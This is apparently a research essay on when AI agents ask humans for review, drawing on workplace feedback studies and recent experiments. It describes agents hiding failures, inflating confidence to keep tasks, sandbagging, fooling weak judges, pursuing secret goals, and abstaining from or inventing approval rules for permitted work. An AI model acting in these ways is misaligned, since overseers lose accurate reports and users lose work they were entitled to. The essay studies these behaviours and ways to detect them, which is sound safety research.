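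Feedback-seeking has a correlation of 0.07 with job performance, so it is associated with only about half a percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was slightly higher for asking than for monitoring, at 0.13 compared with -0.03, though the second figure comes from just two studies. Employees who often hear that their work is poor also seek more feedback, which may lower the correlation even if the feedback helps them.

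Anseel and colleagues left out studies of people seeking advice or help, so their figures mostly cover people asking "How am I doing?" That question is the closest to an agent's request for review. An employee who asks "May I delete these invoices?" has something more specific to gain and may behave differently.

### How the motive affects the answer

Asking for feedback might also fail to improve performance because the answers are poor. To give useful feedback, a manager has to remember the work, compare it with what the organisation expects and explain the difference tactfully. Managers may not bother if they think the employee only wants praise.

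Dahling, O'Malley and Chau (2015), in *Effects of feedback motives on inquiry and performance*, found signs that motives matter to supervisors. They matched employees' answers about their motives with supervisors' ratings of their work. Employees who sought more feedback got higher ratings only if they had little desire to impress. Those with a strong desire to impress could get high ratings even if they seldom asked, perhaps because they had other ways of impressing people. Employees' desire to improve had no detectable effect on the ratings.

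Supervisors can't directly see why an employee asks for feedback, so their reaction depends largely on the motive they assume. IEDP's *The Feedback Gamble*, a summary of research for managers, reports that supervisors rate employees' work more highly when they believe the employees are asking in order to improve, and that they can think less of the work when they suspect the employees are trying to manage their image.

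*Why Do You Ask?* (Minnikin, Beck and Shen, 2022) examined how much effort people put into giving feedback when asked. Its first study surveyed managers about a recent case in which a subordinate had asked for feedback. According to the thesis behind the article, *The Effect of Perceived Feedback-Seeking Motives on Feedback Givers' Effort* (Minnikin, 2020), the 174 managers reported putting more effort into the answer when they thought the subordinate wanted to improve, and less when they thought the subordinate wanted to impress them. These perceptions explained about 4% and 2% of the differences in effort, respectively.

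Seeming to want to improve made the most difference when managers also suspected a wish to impress. Minnikin had predicted that this suspicion would cancel the benefit. Managers apparently forgave some showing off if they thought the subordinate would use the feedback.

Managers might have misremembered their effort, or guessed at the motive afterwards to justify it, so Minnikin also ran an experiment. Participants with management experience had 15 minutes to draw up a schedule, work out a budget and give feedback on a logo by an employee called Joe. Some read that Joe works hard to apply the feedback he gets, and others that he had ignored it before. Separately, some read that Joe was bragging and trying to get praise, and others that he wasn't. Two raters, who didn't know which version each participant had read, scored the quality of the written feedback from 1 to 5.

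Participants wrote better feedback for the Joe who used feedback, by about 0.18 points after adjusting for length, and worse feedback for the Joe who bragged, by about 0.20 points. Bragging did not affect how considerately they worded it. These effects are small, and the participants were online workers paid to advise a fictional person. Minnikin also excluded 155 of the original 520 for not paying attention. A busy manager advising a real person might react more strongly.

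The description of Joe's wish to improve mostly covered whether he had used earlier feedback. Reviewers can observe this in an agent without guessing at its motives. If an agent asks and then ignores the answer, as the cheaper model advised by ARIA often did, its reviewer has good reason to put less thought into the next answer.

### Teaching students when to ask for a hint

The closest human parallel to training an agent to ask comes from schools. The Geometry Cognitive Tutor is a commercial program in which students solve problems step by step and can request hints. Each hint is more specific than the one before, and the last tells the student exactly what to do.

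Many students soon discovered a shortcut, which LearnLab's *Help abuse* describes. They click through the hints too fast to read them, stop at the last one and follow it. In one unit, 36% of students' actions were abuses of this kind, or 14% if a rapid series of clicks counts as a single action. An agent rewarded only for correct results, with no penalty for asking, would have the same reason to get the administrator to do its work.

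To teach students better habits for seeking help, Vincent Aleven, Ido Roll and their colleagues built a model, a set of rules for when a student should ask for a hint. The rules consider factors such as the student's skill, the time spent on the step and what the student had just done. In a version described in EdSurge's *When Asking for Help Hurts Learning* (2015), asking about a step the student probably couldn't solve alone counts as desirable, and requesting more hints without thinking about the earlier ones counts as abuse. The model also flags inappropriate attempts to answer, some of which resemble an agent failing to ask for oversight when it should.

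The researchers then built the Help Tutor, which used the rules to tell students immediately when they were using hints badly. *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) reports a study with 58 students in which the tutor's assessments agreed with independent measures of how students seek help. *Help Helps, but only so Much* (Aleven, Roll and colleagues) reports that the feedback led students to use hints more deliberately.

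It did not help the students learn more geometry. The researchers also tried a larger package that taught students about seeking help and had them judge whether they needed it. These students learned more about how to seek help well, but they did not learn more geometry, and they sought help no better when they worked on paper. The project page, *Towards Tutoring Metacognition* by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, lists learning with the software, later behaviour and later learning as separate goals. The results support separating them, because progress on one goal did not guarantee progress on the others.

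One possible reason is that students already knew how to ask well but preferred a correct answer now to understanding geometry later. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the main problem may be getting students to use skills they already have. Codex did something similar on HiL-Bench, where it asked far more questions once told it had to.

Another possibility is that the rules were wrong. When the researchers first applied an early version to records of students' work, it classified 72% of all actions as unproductive, which could mean that students used the program very badly or that the standard was too strict. The analysis in EdSurge covered 38 students and more than 6,000 steps on which they had made an error. It suggested that asking for help is sometimes associated with worse learning. If so, a tutor may be wrong to encourage students to ask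 whenever a step looks too hard.

The disappointing result is less discouraging for AI than it looks, because an agent usually asks in order to make a better decision now, and it doesn't matter whether it learns any geometry. On HiL-Bench, the model trained on its questions also solved more tasks, because each answer supplied a fact it needed, whereas a hint can replace the thinking a student is supposed to practise. It is more worrying that students who had learned what good help-seeking was in one setting did not practise it in another, because an agent that asks well in training could likewise stop when the job looks different.

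### From human costs to reward terms

Most of what employees weigh has a counterpart in how designers train agents.

| For a person | For an agent in training |
|---|---|
| **A better result** | A higher score for the task |
| **Effort and delay** | A penalty for each request, or a lower score for finishing late |
| **Looking weak, or looking careful** | A change in the grader's score because the grader saw the request |
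| **Hurt pride** | No established counterpart |

Suppose an answer would raise the agent's expected task score by v, each request costs c, and seeing the request changes the grader's score by i. The agent gains by asking when

v + i > c.

Suppose c is 0.05 and an answer about the invoices would add 0.12 to the task score. If graders don't react to the request itself, i is 0 and the agent gains by asking. If they find questions irritating and take off 0.10 on average, asking adds only 0.02, which is less than c, so the agent does better by guessing. If they like a conscientious agent and add 0.10, the agent gains by asking even when it already knows the answer and v is 0.

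Designers choose c, but they may not know that i exists. When people or models grade a whole piece of work, the overall score includes i but doesn't show it separately. i can also vary with the agent's record, as the managers' opinions of Bob did.

Agents and people would come to hold back from asking for different reasons. The students in Ashford and Northcraft's study acted on what they imagined observers would think. Reinforcement learning uses the scores graders actually give, so an agent that asks often enough should stop making the fundamental feedback error. It would learn the graders' real preferences, including the bad ones. But an agent that hardly ever asks may never discover that its graders would have approved.

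Ego protection is harder to apply to AI agents. A person may avoid feedback even when no one else would see it, because the answer would hurt. An agent would have an equivalent incentive only if unflattering answers lowered its reward, regardless of the task or the grader. An agent might still avoid a reviewer who finds a lot of faults, but the extra steps and lower score that come with corrections could explain this without any appeal to pride.

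The studies of employees suggest looking for an image motive by keeping the task the same and changing who sees the request. A designer could let an agent ask about the same invoices under two conditions, with the grader seeing the requests in one and only the finished work in the other. If the agent asks more when the grader can see its requests, it is probably asking partly to impress the grader. If it asks less, it has probably learned that questions lower its score. Experiments on strategic behaviour in language models change incentives similarly.

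Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because the agent might not believe what it is told about the grader, or might react to the wording of the instructions. Asking the agent for its reasons would be a poor substitute. Employees can at least fill in a motives questionnaire anonymously, with nothing to gain from their answers, but an agent's answers would come from the policy that training had shaped. If graders had rewarded the agent for sounding conscientious, it would probably sound conscientious on the questionnaire too.

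## Requests made for appearance or advantage

If graders like conscientious questions, an agent can raise its score by asking about the invoices when it already knows the answer. This is a strategic request, one that an agent makes, withholds or words to gain something other than a better decision. A strategic request whose purpose is to look careful is a performative request. The clean-up job gives an agent several openings:

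| What the agent does | Example | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Stays silent to keep the task** | It doesn't mention the failed backup, because the administrator would stop the job | The reward for finishing |
| **Asks about easy matters to look careful** | It asks whether to merge two identical records | Credit for caution |
| **Asks about everything to shift blame** | It seeks approval for each of 4,000 deletions | A lighter penalty for errors that a person approved |
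| **Words a request to win approval** | It calls the 310 accounts "past the retention limit" and leaves out the invoices | A quick yes |
| **Hands back a hard task** | It returns a difficult merge that it could probably have done | No failure on its record |

Counting an agent's requests would not reveal whether it makes them for appearance or advantage. An agent that asks about everything looks the most cautious, but it may make nothing safer. Suppose an agent loses 20 points for a wrong deletion if it acted alone, nothing if a person approved the deletion, and 0.1 points for each request. Asking then raises its expected score whenever the risk of error is above 0.5%, even if the administrator approves every deletion unread and the agent deletes the same invoices it would have deleted without asking.

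Each behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. An agent might not mention the backup because it never noticed the failure, or might ask about identical records because it is poorly calibrated. The request looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about what else changes the agent's behaviour.

### A habit that scores well or a plan to mislead

Even a request that improves the agent's score needn't be planned. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot hand that was trained on people's ratings to grasp an object. It learned to look as if it were grasping the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference. The paper compares such cases to weeds that evolved to resemble crops. Farmers pulled out the weeds they could recognise, so the lookalikes survived without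 any planning.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes conditioned deception from tactical deception, which is done for its effect on another's beliefs. In its example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. Habit is the more likely explanation if the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it.

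The same test can help show whether an agent makes requests out of habit or to suit its reviewer. Suppose an agent often asks about identical records, and the designer tells it that a different reviewer, who dislikes needless questions, will grade today's work. An agent that chooses its requests to suit its reviewer should stop asking at once, while one that asks out of habit should continue until further training changes the habit. The test works only if the agent believes what the designer tells it.

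Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, recommends comparing falsehoods that benefit the model with falsehoods that don't. For example, a model protects its profits by denying an illegal trade it made, but gains nothing by confessing to a trade it never made. If it does both equally often, it is just unreliable. The database agent can be tested the same way, with a fault that would stop the job and one that wouldn't. If the agent reports neither, that suggests it rarely reports faults. If it fails to report only the fault that would stop the job, that suggests the consequence affects what it reports.

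An agent's own explanation of its reasons is weaker evidence. Shkolnikov points out that a later question changes the model's state before it answers, so it may have just made up the explanation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) urges similar caution about anecdotes. In the 1970s, researchers who taught sign language to apes interpreted impressive combinations of signs as sentences. When Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest utterance was 16 signs, nearly all of them repeated demands for an orange. An agent that keeps producing questions until its score rises could similarly look thoughtful.

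One experiment on reporting, in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), comes close to the comparison that Shkolnikov recommends. Simulated agents competed to market products, run chatbots or fish in a shared lake. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a report removed the accused immediately. Half the agents ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which involved reporting.

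In the marketing and chatbot competitions, these agents' reports were false much more often than those of agents fine-tuned on good advice and secure code. In the fishing scenario, their reports were mostly accurate. The difference fits the incentives, since a marketer gains when any rival is removed, but a fishing agent gains most when those who overfish are removed. A general habit of false accusation would have shown up in all three settings. Some of the badly tuned agents also wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors.

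This is good evidence that a model can use a reporting channel strategically without being trained to. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, because the researchers deliberately damaged the model and instructed every agent to compete.

### The Confidence Game

The most developed theory covers agents that stay silent to keep a task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. Before each task, the agent reports its confidence, and the user then either delegates the task or does it themselves. The agent can keep the task by reporting high confidence, so reporting low confidence acts as a request for the user to take it back.

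Let r be the value of a finished task, e the effort of doing it oneself and c the agent's fee. Users who do the work always succeed and get r - e. If they delegate to an agent that succeeds with probability p, they get rp - c on average. Delegating is better when rp - c > r - e, which gives

p > 1 - (e - c)/r.

With r = 10, e = 4 and c = 1, doing the work is worth 6 and delegating is worth 10p - 1, so the user should delegate when p is above 0.7.

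Suppose the agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, and only the agent knows which kind it has. Delegating an easy task is worth 7.5 to the user, which is 1.5 more than doing it oneself. Delegating a hard one is worth 0.5, which is 5.5 less. One hard task that the agent passes off as easy therefore cancels the gain from nearly four easy ones. The user should act on high reports only when at least 79% of them come from easy tasks.

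The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever brings in the most fees. The user also doesn't know the agent's ability, defined here as how often its tasks are easy. If easy and hard tasks are equally common and strategic agents always report high confidence, a report of high confidence is worth acting on only if the chance that the agent is honest is at least 73%.

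#### Why honest reporting unravels

An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. If every agent reported honestly, including the strategic ones, the user would believe every report of high confidence and would blame any failure that followed on bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed. Honest reporting by every agent is therefore not an equilibrium. Arghal and colleagues prove this for a game of two rounds, under a mild condition on how the last round goes.

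How often a strategic agent inflates its confidence depends on what a failure does to its reputation. Let w be the weight it gives to the current fee, with 1 - w for the next one. Suppose that a failure would end the user's trust and a success would not. Inflating on a hard task earns w now and has an 85% chance of losing 1 - w later, so it pays when

w > 0.85(1 - w),

or when w is above about 0.46. For a user who delegates after high reports and not after low ones, the full results are:

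| The user's trust after delegating | When the agent inflates on every hard task |
|---|---|
| **Survives a failure** | Always |
| **Survives only a success** | When w is above 0.46 |
| **Ends whatever the outcome** | When w is above 0.50 |

Below these thresholds, the agent still inflates some of the time. If it stopped, users would go back to treating failures as bad luck, and the agent could inflate without penalty. Where a failure would make the agent lose the user's trust, making the agent more patient doesn't reduce this remaining inflation. In the main form of this equilibrium, greater patience instead changes how often the user forgives a failure. Inflation also rises as the user's trust grows.

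#### Avoiding the test

The user sees how the agent performs only after delegating, so a low report also hides the agent's ability. Suppose the next fee matters nine times as much as the current one, and one failure would end the user's trust. On an easy task with an 85% chance of success, a high report is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.865 of a fee. A low report gives up the current fee but doesn't put the next one at risk, so it is worth 0.9. The agent therefore does better by understating its confidence.

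This calculation takes the user's reactions as fixed. If the user also responds sensibly, an agent never gains by reporting low confidence on easy tasks to a user who delegates only after high-confidence reports. In equilibrium, such false modesty benefits the agent only if the user takes a low report to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as a high one. That requires the user to think the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. If the chance of honesty is 30%, for example, strategic agents would have to report high confidence on hard tasks at least 43 percentage points more often than on easy ones. Such equilibria exist, but they seem unlikely to describe an ordinary workplace.

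More plausibly, an agent might hand back a hard task partly to gain trust. When all strategic agents claim high confidence, a truthful report of low confidence convinces the user that the agent is honest, so the user gives it the next task. The user also benefits in this case.

### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They set r = 1, e = 0.5 and c = 0.1, which puts the user's threshold at 0.6. In each trial the prompt gave the model its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and the model chose which of the two figures to report. Any false report therefore had a cause other than the model misjudging its own ability.

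The prompt explained the fees, said the user would reason correctly from the evidence, and told the model to maximise its total payoff over two rounds. It also said a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, then assigned the role: "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY." Before choosing, the model had to write down the payoff it expected from each report. The researchers varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

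The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it knew it would probably fail, and low confidence on only 1.7% of the tasks it would probably complete. The table compares its inflation on hard tasks with the equilibrium.

| Reputation | Weight on the current fee | Equilibrium | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survives a failure** | 0.05 | 100% | 55% |
| **Survives a failure** | 0.65 | 100% | 75% |
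| **Survives only a success** | 0.05 | 57% | 57% |
| **Survives only a success** | 0.65 | 100% | 69% |

The model's relative restraint came mostly from underestimating the benefits of inflating its reports, and had little to do with honesty. When it expected a higher payoff from one of the two reports, it chose that report 95% of the time. But it estimated a 68% chance that users would accept a high report in cases where they were certain to accept it, and it underestimated how well its reputation would survive. A model that had the same instructions but predicted its user's behavior more accurately would probably inflate more.

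The 56% figure also depends on the prompt's wording. In four other versions, the rate ranged from 62% to 86%. Arghal and colleagues excluded another version from their rates because it didn't explain what the user wanted, and the model often mistakenly assumed that a dishonest agent should report the opposite of the truth. This mistake suggests that the model was working out how to play a role.

#### Questions with real answers

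In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of them several times, both when simply asked for its confidence and inside the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| **Average confidence** | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| **Correct answers** | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| **Extra confidence on correct answers compared with wrong ones** | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
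| **Correct when at least 90% confident** | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points, but only 3.5 points of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from more wrong answers, and the researchers could not establish why the game made the model less accurate. The third row matters more for a user, because confidence is useful only if it is higher when the answer is right, and the game halved the difference between the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. In the game, 56% of the confidence reports were exactly 100%.

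On questions where the model had plainly stated confidence below 60%, it reported at least 60% in the game 65% of the time. Some of those figures would probably have risen anyway if the researchers had simply asked again, because they chose questions on which the model's first figure was low.

#### What the user loses

Arghal and colleagues estimated the harm by comparing three cases: a user who does all the work, a user with an honest agent, and a user who believes every report from an agent with the model's measured behaviour. The difference between the first two is the possible gain from delegation. The trusting user lost 68% of that gain, averaged over the beliefs tested.

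A user who knew how the agent distorted its reports could recover only part of the loss. About 71% of the loss comes from destroyed information. If an agent reports 85% for both easy and hard tasks, even a sceptical user can't tell them apart and can only delegate both or neither. The remaining 29% comes from the user believing the distorted reports.

The result also depends on how able the agents are. If all are strategic and fewer than 64% are of the more able type, the trusting user would do better without any agent. Even if all are of the more able type, the loss is 36% of the possible gain. These figures come from a calculation with no human participants, which used the experiment's prices and a perfectly rational rule for updating beliefs. Other versions of the prompt gave losses of up to 85%.

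### Whose incentive it was

The fee, the instruction to maximise it and the word "strategic" all came from the researchers. Shkolnikov uses the term "emergence misattribution" for treating a goal that the prompt assigns to a character as the model's own. Smith and colleagues raise the related problem that a model in a fictional role may be following instructions without intending to deceive anyone. The experiments therefore show what gpt-oss-120b does when given this incentive and role, but they are not evidence that deployed agents want fees or inflate their confidence to earn them. A run with the same fees and no "strategic" label would help to separate the effect of the incentive from that of the role.

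The theory covers more cases than the experiments because it applies wherever the incentive exists. A company that sells an agent may charge for each task, and could then prefer a version that seldom hands work back. Training could also produce such an agent unintentionally. If the database agent earns reward only for jobs it keeps and finishes, sending a message that might end the job carries the same penalty as reporting low confidence in the game.

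### Failures that agents keep to themselves

Direct evidence shows that agents stay silent about problems, though it reveals little about why. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle in the environment, such as a broken tool for reading files. The instructions were ordinary and never encouraged lying. When the agents couldn't open a file they needed, Kimi K2 answered without mentioning the problem in 97.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1, which did best, in 27.5%. In another task, GLM-4.5 used a different file with a similar name 90% of the time and didn't tell the user. Some agents wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as a download.

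The researchers call this deception, which they define by behaviour as a final report that makes an agent's work look more successful than it was. That definition includes reports caused by a plan to hide the failure, a learned habit of always supplying an answer, or confusion about what happened. Strict answer formats made the behaviour much more common, which suggests that some agents gave no warning partly because the format left no obvious place for one. The models are also more than a year old.

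Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, found that newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, also often failed to report problems they had noticed. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose automatic tests were faulty and could reject correct solutions. In 44% of 1,800 runs, a model's visible reasoning or code comments expressed concern about the tests, but only 12% of final answers did. The models could have added a sentence about the tests to any answer.

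### Handing back work that the agent could do

An agent may hand back a hard task because it has correctly judged that it would fail, or because it has learned that declining is safe. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a common scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining. A rational agent would answer when its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, and at λ = 4.5 the threshold is 82%.

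Training can discourage a model from answering even questions it usually gets right. Suppose a model starts by answering everything and is right 60% of the time overall, but 95% of the time on one group of questions. Its average score is 0.6 - 0.4 × 4.5 = -1.2, so training pushes it to answer less. If one shared tendency governs all its answers, it will also answer less in the strong group, where each answer scores 0.95 - 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725 on average.

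As the model answers less, it gets fewer results that could correct the mistake. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades at the same rate. Meanwhile the average score climbs from -1.2 towards 0, which looks like improvement. In their test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped within ten training steps answering questions that it could still solve.

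An agent trained this way would hand back easy merges along with hard ones, and it would not need to foresee embarrassment to do so. Planned underperformance looks different, at least when the model writes down its plan. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce a test in which Claude 3.7 read documents stating that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. The model wrote that it would probably ask the user about this in a real situation, but it planned to give some wrong answers instead. It then decided that the test was about ethics and submitted correct answers.

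### Requests that lean towards a yes

The facts in a request strongly affect whether people approve it. In an experiment from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 29 of 120 with a much fuller one. Most of the drop came from adding facts, and rearranging the same facts had no clear effect. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to 86%. An agent that chooses what its reviewer sees could therefore strongly influence the decision, although in this study the researchers designed the prompts.

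Evidence that models shape what they write to please people comes mostly from work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In one case from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), someone asks whether they were wrong not to tip when picking up food. When the person gave no opinion, the model answered no in 14 of 15 samples. When the person added that they thought it was wrong, the model answered yes in 4 of 5. Because only the opinion changed, this is good evidence that it caused the switch.

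*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes sycophancy to training that optimises for human approval. It adds that if each round of human input creates pressure to agree, oversight that relies on it could make sycophancy worse. A sycophantic agent might describe the deletion in whatever terms the administrator seemed to favour. This extrapolation is reasonable, but the experiments measured answers to questions, and agents might behave differently when requesting permission.

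### Is there any performative asking?

The nearest parallel is *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), which trained a model with 3 billion parameters to predict the next line of everyday conversations and had a language model score each attempt. The scores rose throughout training, but human judges never preferred the trained model's lines to the real ones. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies padded with needless affirmations and side details. The padding raised the score without improving the replies, much as a performative request would raise an agent's score without improving its decisions. But the model wasn't asking anyone for a decision, so the study shows only that training against a judge can reward the appearance of good work.

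Other work shows that developers take this possibility seriously. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists "overly cautious responses" among its examples of models exploiting a reward learned from human feedback. *InfoPO* (2026) includes a check for generic questions such as "Could you tell me more?", which can draw long replies and so earn a reward meant for informative ones. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a reward that penalises generic questions from the start. These precautions are evidence that designers expect such behaviour, but not that it occurs.

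Audience effects are also easier to find in models' writing style than in their requests. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models' language shifts when their instructions mention monitoring, but the experiment did not measure whether they asked for approval more often.

Agents may also make needless requests because they misjudge when to ask or follow a mistaken rule. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model without special training was right 78.2% of the time when it could ask questions, compared with 79.2% for a method that never asked, because it couldn't tell when a question was necessary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the notes that agents write so that they can continue a long task later. Some notes contained an invented rule that an ordinary action needed approval, and an agent that reads such a note may ask for approval because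 it believes the rule is real. Replacing the vague instruction "Some actions need approval" with a specific one cut the share of notes with invented restrictions from 5.0% to 1.8%.

None of these studies found an agent asking an overseer about something it already knew in order to look careful, so performative asking is still a hypothesis. The incentive could easily arise, and models respond to similar incentives in other settings, but a high number of questions does not establish the motive.

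A researcher can better test a request by checking whether the answer makes any difference. The reward in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* compares the predicted result with and without the user's reply, and a similar comparison could serve as the test. For requests for permission, the researcher would have to change the reply to a no instead of removing it, because a routine yes changes nothing even when the agent was right to ask. If an agent asks to delete invoices and deletes them despite the no, it wasn't asking for a decision.

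Gomez's study has the best evidence against performative asking. In two of the conditions, the models had a tool for reporting problems with the tests to an independent authority. They used it 154 times, and 153 of the reports correctly identified the fault. A model that reported problems just to seem careful would probably have filed more vague complaints. The models also weren't using reports as an excuse to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reported most often, worked longer in the runs where it filed a report, and it solved as many problems with the tool as without it.

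The models were instructed that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Every test they could report was faulty, so the study could detect wrong diagnoses but not complaints about sound tests. Giving the models the same tool on a mixture of sound and faulty tests would measure how often they report sound tests as faulty.

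## Rewarding honest disclosure and auditing silence

The models that Gomez tested often noticed faulty tests without mentioning them in their final answers. Training can encourage this silence, because a grader usually gives an answer one overall score and an admission may lower it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces a way to remove that penalty. The model writes a separate report, called a confession, on where it broke its instructions, and training rewards that report only for honesty.

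### How confession training works

1. The model answers a request, and the usual reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model to report on that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, stated or implied, and judges whether it followed each one. It also lists ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
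4. A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy.
5. Training applies this score only to the report, so nothing in the report can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

Step 5 matters most. Suppose the database agent has deleted the unpaid invoices, its grader hasn't noticed, and the job has earned 1 point. The agent earns another point if the judge accepts its report. The judge accepts a true confession 90% of the time and a false claim of compliance 50% of the time, so confessing earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points on average and denying earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If an admission also cancelled the point for the job, confessing would earn only 0.9, and training would favour denial.

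The method works in this example even though the judge is easy to fool. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, gives the general argument. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training on the task will favour the trick. But even if a lie in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the truth scores better as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect this to be the normal case, because a model that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

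The argument depends on the difference between the two acceptance rates. A judge who doesn't know about the invoices might accept "I followed all instructions" 95% of the time. An agent would then do better by denying the fault than by confessing with a 90% chance of acceptance.

The judge doesn't need a record of whether the model complied, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of building special ones. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI used the confession step in 25% of training.

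### What the confessions revealed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and scheming. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. In that case, the model would have failed to confess 8.8% of its violations if it broke instructions in half its answers, or 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

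In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong answers, but the model confessed more often when it broke the length rule, eventually almost every time.

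This is the best evidence for the argument from easy honesty, because the model was learning to fool a judge and to be truthful with it at the same time. It is also a favourable case, because anyone can check a word count once the model admits the count is wrong. Checking whether a deletion harmed the finance department takes knowledge the judge may not have.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken, rather than write that it was unsure whether it had done anything wrong. That is useful, but the training may have improved thoroughness more than honesty. The tests pressured the model to misbehave in the task, not to lie about it afterwards.

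Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In this test, the model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%. After training, it often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But the reason matters more to an overseer than the wrong answers do. An administrator would respond very differently to "I deleted 310 invoices" and "I deleted 310 invoices and kept quiet about the backup so that you wouldn't stop me".

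Almost all the failures to confess in OpenAI's original tests happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This suggests the model was rarely hiding anything. It also limits what confessions can catch, because an agent that never registered the invoices, like the CoinRun agent that never registered the coin, has nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

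### Other ways to train admissions

A separate channel might help because models' ordinary reports are less forthcoming after cheating. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 44 model versions on tasks where the tests conflicted with the instructions. After correcting for errors in its keyword search, it estimates that agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of final reports when they had not cheated and 51% when they had. An overseer who relies on voluntary reports is therefore less likely to learn of such a conflict when the agent has cheated.

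Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used much simpler material to train a model to admit its errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and put each into two short dialogues, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the user asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. After fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples, they gave it tasks with a second goal, such as booking every flight with one expensive airline, and told it to keep that goal confidential.

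When questioned, the original model always denied having a secret goal. The trained model admitted to its secret goals with an F1 score of 0.98 (like Ask-F1, this combines precision and recall), and it almost never admitted to one it didn't have. But it still pursued secret goals about as often as the original model did. These goals were also written in its instructions, and a model might find it harder to describe a goal it acquired in training.

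The method makes the model much less accurate, because half the dialogues train it to give wrong answers. In *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the model from *Spilling the Beans* on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. It got 43% wrong, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Training on GPT-4.1's own mistakes instead of invented ones lowered the error rate to 11%, but the honesty no longer generalized well. Under instructions to conceal a mistake, this version confessed to wrong answers only 5 percentage points more often than to right ones, compared with 48 points for a version trained on invented mistakes.

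Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing. A developer could train a copy of an agent this way, question the copy and keep the original agent in use. *Split Personality Training* (2026) similarly puts the honest reporter in add-on parameters that are switched off during the model's ordinary use.

### Why confession rewards do not carry over to requests

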